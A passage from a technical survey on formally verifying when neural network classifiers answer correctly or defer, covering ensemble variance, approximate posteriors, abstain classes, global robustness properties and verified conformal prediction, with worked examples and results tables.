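| Bounded signal | The signal stays on one side of the threshold throughout the region | Formal verification |
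| Informative signal | The signal is high where the network is wrong | Tests on labelled data |
| Correct or deferred | At every input in the region, the answer is correct or the system defers | Formal verification, if the correct answer is known |

The methods described so far prove that a signal is bounded.

### Low variance and wrong answers

Suppose the true value at $x$ is $|x|$, but all the training inputs are positive. Three networks learn the functions $0.99x$, $x$ and $1.01x$, which fit the training data closely. On the region $[-2, -1]$, their mean output is $x$ and the true value is $-x$, so the error is between 2 and 4. The variance of their outputs is about $0.00007x^2$, which never exceeds 0.0003 in this region. If the ensemble defers when the variance is above 0.01, a verifier can prove that it never defers in this region, although it is wrong at every input there.

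The proof is correct. The networks agree because they all model the output as proportional to the input, and training data with only positive inputs cannot show whether this holds for negative inputs. An exact Bayesian posterior over the slope would have the same problem, since more positive examples would narrow the posterior around 1 and further lower the variance at negative inputs.

Whether a signal is high where the network is wrong therefore has to be tested empirically. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) use the same kind of curve as Feng and colleagues, which plots accuracy against the share of cases rejected and so requires correct labels. They point out that when new data differ from the training data, measuring the resulting uncertainty requires labelled examples of the new kind. Their alternative signal needs no such examples.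 It measures how much one can distort the model's probabilities before its prediction changes. It sometimes did better than standard signals, but they tested it on simpler classifiers than neural networks.

### Approximate posteriors

Kwiatkowska and Zhang share Gillis and Trappenberg's concern that standard inference methods tend to underestimate uncertainty. This is a bigger problem for certificates that a system will proceed than for certificates that it will defer. Suppose an approximation halves the standard deviation of every weight in a single linear layer, which divides the variance by four. If the true posterior gives a variance of 0.2 throughout a region and the threshold is 0.1, the system should defer. The approximation gives 0.05, so a verifier would certify that it proceeds. A certificate of deferral still holds if the approximation understates the variance everywhere, because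 the true variance is then even further above the threshold.

A better approximation reduces this problem, but it doesn't make the predictions correct, as Izmailov and colleagues showed with HMC networks on shifted data.

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that the posterior itself is the wrong tool because it depends on a prior that scarce data cannot correct, and because it can look much the same whether the evidence is weak or absent. They favor models that output a set of probability distributions, and report that these detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did. However, they are advocating their own approach, and better average detection does not guarantee anything about a particular region.

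### Small regions around chosen inputs

Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. If each of 784 pixels can move by 0.1 in either direction, the region fills at most $0.2^{784} \approx 10^{-548}$ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise, but the region usually also excludes the same digit in another person's handwriting. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list object movement and lighting among the realistic changes that per-pixel limits describe poorly.

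Running a verifier on a random sample of familiar inputs gives an estimate of the share of all such inputs it could certify. If it certifies 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it could certify at least 86% of all images from the same source. No comparable estimate exists for unfamiliar images in general, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a system might encounter.

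### Variation between training seeds

Two networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All reached an accuracy of about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A leading verifier then had five minutes per image to prove that the label stayed the same around each of 100 test images:

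| Largest pixel change | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The same experiment on images of the Martian surface gave standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points. Le and Cao also divided each set of test images in half to see whether the best seeds on one half were also the best on the other. This held for digits, but the correlation was much weaker for Mars. The Mars result is hard to interpret, because a share measured on 50 images has a sampling error of about 7 points, as large as most of the differences between seeds.

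The study tested the labels of single networks, not deferral signals. But the members of a deep ensemble also differ by random seed, so a check that requires every member to pass depends on the worst seed. A developer can choose the seed with the most certificates without invalidating any of them, but the share certified on the images used for that choice will tend to overstate the share certified on new images. Retraining the network voids all the old certificates.

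### Proving that answers are correct or deferred

Let $y$ be the correct answer for every input in a region $X$. The property that matters for the whole system is

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \hat y(x) = y \;\text{ or }\; u(x) > \tau.$$

For classification, the bounds from earlier sections are enough to check this. If the system answers only when the top averaged probability is at least $t$, it can give a wrong answer only if some wrong class reaches $t$. The verifier therefore needs to prove only that

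$$\bar p_k(x) < t \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and every wrong class } k.$$

Suppose the threshold $t$ is 0.75, the correct class has a probability between 0.35 and 0.95, and the two wrong classes never exceed 0.60 and 0.40. These bounds prove that every answer the system gives in the region is correct, although they don't determine whether it defers. Proving this can also require less coverage from weight boxes than certifying deferral. The uncovered mass $1 - m$ must be below $t$, so with two classes the boxes need to hold more than 25% of the posterior, compared with more than 50% to certify deferral at the same threshold.

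When a model predicts a number and defers if the variance exceeds a threshold, a verifier can split the input region into pieces and prove for each one either that the error is small or that the variance is above the threshold.

This kind of proof requires knowing the correct answer, so a developer can run it on labelled test cases but not on new cases after deployment. A system that always defers also satisfies the property, so the proof is meaningful only when reported with the share of cases the system answers.

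### Classifiers with an abstain class

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) make deferral one of the network's output classes. The verifier must show that, at every input in the region, the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high as each wrong class.

Checking the correct class and the abstain class separately can fail even when the property holds. For example, suppose $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the correct class leads a wrong class by $0.5 + x$, and the abstain class leads the same wrong class by $0.5 - x$. Each lead is negative somewhere, but their average is always 0.5, so at least one is positive at every input. A verifier can use this because a weighted average of scores is linear, which makes it easy to bound.

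Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained such networks with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they certified that the network would either classify correctly or defer on at least 36.4% of the images under pixel changes of up to 8/255. Few people would want to use this network, however, because its accuracy on unaltered images was only 44.4%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several abstain classes so that different ones could catch different attacks. Adding classes alone did not help, because the network used only a few of them. Training that encouraged it to use them all raised the certified share by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on handwritten digits.

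Deferral also has theoretical limits. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) that, in two-class problems, an abstaining classifier can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, whatever rule the designer chooses for when it abstains.

Tramèr (2021) shows that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a system answers correctly on an original image and either answers correctly or defers on every version altered by at most $\epsilon$. Given a version altered by at most $\epsilon/2$, one could search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system answers. The search must succeed because the original is among them, and any image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the system's answer is correct. The detector therefore yields a classifier that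 is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$, although the search may take far too long to be practical. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. A very strong claim about deferral should therefore be doubted as much as a similar claim about robust classification.

### Guarantees across the whole input space

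Verifiers can also cover many inputs at once by comparing them in pairs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other to get the same label if the network's confidence on either one is above $\tau$. Without the confidence condition, any network with a class boundary would fail, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close.

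This property protects every input that the network labels correctly. If the network's confidence on an altered version is above $\tau$, it must give that version the same correct label. Otherwise the system defers.

The 2024 method gives a solver two copies of the network and replaces the softmax with an approximation. The approximation can put the confidence off by up to 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, so the method is suitable only for problems with few classes. The networks had at most 50 neurons. For a network that predicted credit risk, the solver proved the property for thresholds above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. The network's accuracy was only 71%, on a dataset where 70% of applicants have the same label. A network that gives everyone the same label would pass at any threshold, so the proof doesn't show that confident answers are correct.

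Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, verify larger networks by tracking the difference between the two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1, one can write them as

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ between −1 and 1. The shared term $a$ cancels in the difference, which keeps the bounds tight as the verifier moves through the layers.

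They also propose a weaker, symmetric property that requires the same label only if the network is confident about both inputs. They recommend it for systems that send low-confidence cases to a person. These are some of the results, with a limit of two hours:

| Network | Largest input change | Threshold | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, 80 neurons | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved in 58 s |
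| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved in 6,914 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| Human activity, 500 neurons | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| Human activity, 500 neurons | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved in 11 s |

The proofs for the activity network cover all 561 sensor inputs over their full normalized range, but those for collision avoidance cover only part of the input space.

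The symmetric property is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't cover inputs on which the system defers, which most need protection. For example, suppose a two-class network's score difference is simply its input $x$, so it chooses class A for positive inputs and class B for negative ones. If the system answers only when confidence is above 0.75, $x$ must be more than about 1.1 from zero. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, and the symmetric property holds for changes of up to 1.5. But at $x = -0.3$ the network chooses B with a confidence of 0.57, so the system defers. If B is correct, an attacker can move the input to 1.2, where the network chooses A with a confidence of 0.77 and the system gives a wrong answer. Protecting deferred inputs as well requires the stronger property from 2024.

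### Conformal prediction with verified bounds

Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible labels instead of a single one and limits how often the list misses the correct label. The developer scores several thousand labelled calibration inputs, for example by one minus the model's probability for the correct class, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of the scores stay below. For a new input, the list contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. The list includes the correct label with probability at least 90% if the calibration and new inputs are exchangeable, as they are when drawn independently from the same source.

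An attack breaks this assumption. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) restores the guarantee with verified bounds. For each label, the method uses the highest probability that the label could have at any input within $\epsilon$ of the received one. The original input lies in that region, so every label that would have been listed for it is still listed. A second version verifies only the calibration inputs and sets a looser cutoff, so the system needs no verifier while in use.

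A system could answer when the list has exactly one label and defer otherwise. It can then give a wrong answer only when the list misses the correct label, so wrong answers make up at most 10% of all cases. But if the system answers only 20% of cases, up to half of its answers could be wrong.

With a target of 90%, Jeary and colleagues obtained these results on attacked images from the first version of their method:

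| Images | Possible labels | Correct label listed, ordinary method | Average list, ordinary method | Correct label listed, verified method | Average list, verified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.8% | 1.7 | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.0% | 6.7 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 |

Correcting a shortfall of one or two percentage points made the lists much longer. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 4.5 labels, so at least 38% of them had more than one label, and the system would defer on all of those. The attacks were also very small. A total Euclidean change of 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.0005.

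The guarantee requires a known limit on the attack and an original input from the same source as the calibration data, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs. Jeary and colleagues tested single networks, but their method works with any sound bounds on class probabilities, so a developer could use bounds on the averaged prediction of an ensemble or BNN.

### The workload from undecided regions

A deployed system can verify the region within $\epsilon$ of each input and answer only if the label and the decision to proceed stay the same throughout. If an attacker has changed the input by at most $\epsilon$, the original is in that region, and the system would have given it the same answer. Deferring to a person whenever verification is inconclusive preserves this guarantee, but many of those inputs would have been safe to answer.

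The results of Le and Cao give an idea of the cost. Suppose a system receives 1,000 digits a day and sends a digit to a person whenever the verifier cannot certify its label for pixel changes of up to 0.007:

| Network | Certified | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 254 | 746 |
| Mean | 543 | 457 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 832 | 168 |

Without attacks, a network of this kind would mislabel only about five of the 1,000 digits. Most of the reviewers' work would therefore protect against attacks that may never happen, and the amount of work would depend heavily on the random seed.

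The alternative is to apply the ordinary threshold to the undecided cases. Reviewers would see far fewer images, but the average network would have no guarantee for 457 of its 1,000 decisions. The developer can reduce that number without weakening the guarantee by first running a quick attack on each undecided region. If the attack finds inputs that receive different decisions, the case can go straight to a person, and the verifier can use its remaining time on the other regions.

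Deferring on undecided regions also gives an attacker another way to overload the reviewers, who are part of the system's defense. Instead of pushing the signal past the threshold, the attacker can move an input to a point where verification is inconclusive. To rule this out for an original image, the developer has to certify a region of twice the radius, because the attacker can move the input by $\epsilon$ and the verifier then checks everything within another $\epsilon$. This could greatly reduce the certified share, which fell on average from 81.6% to 22.3% in Le and Cao's experiment when the allowed pixel change increased by only a third.
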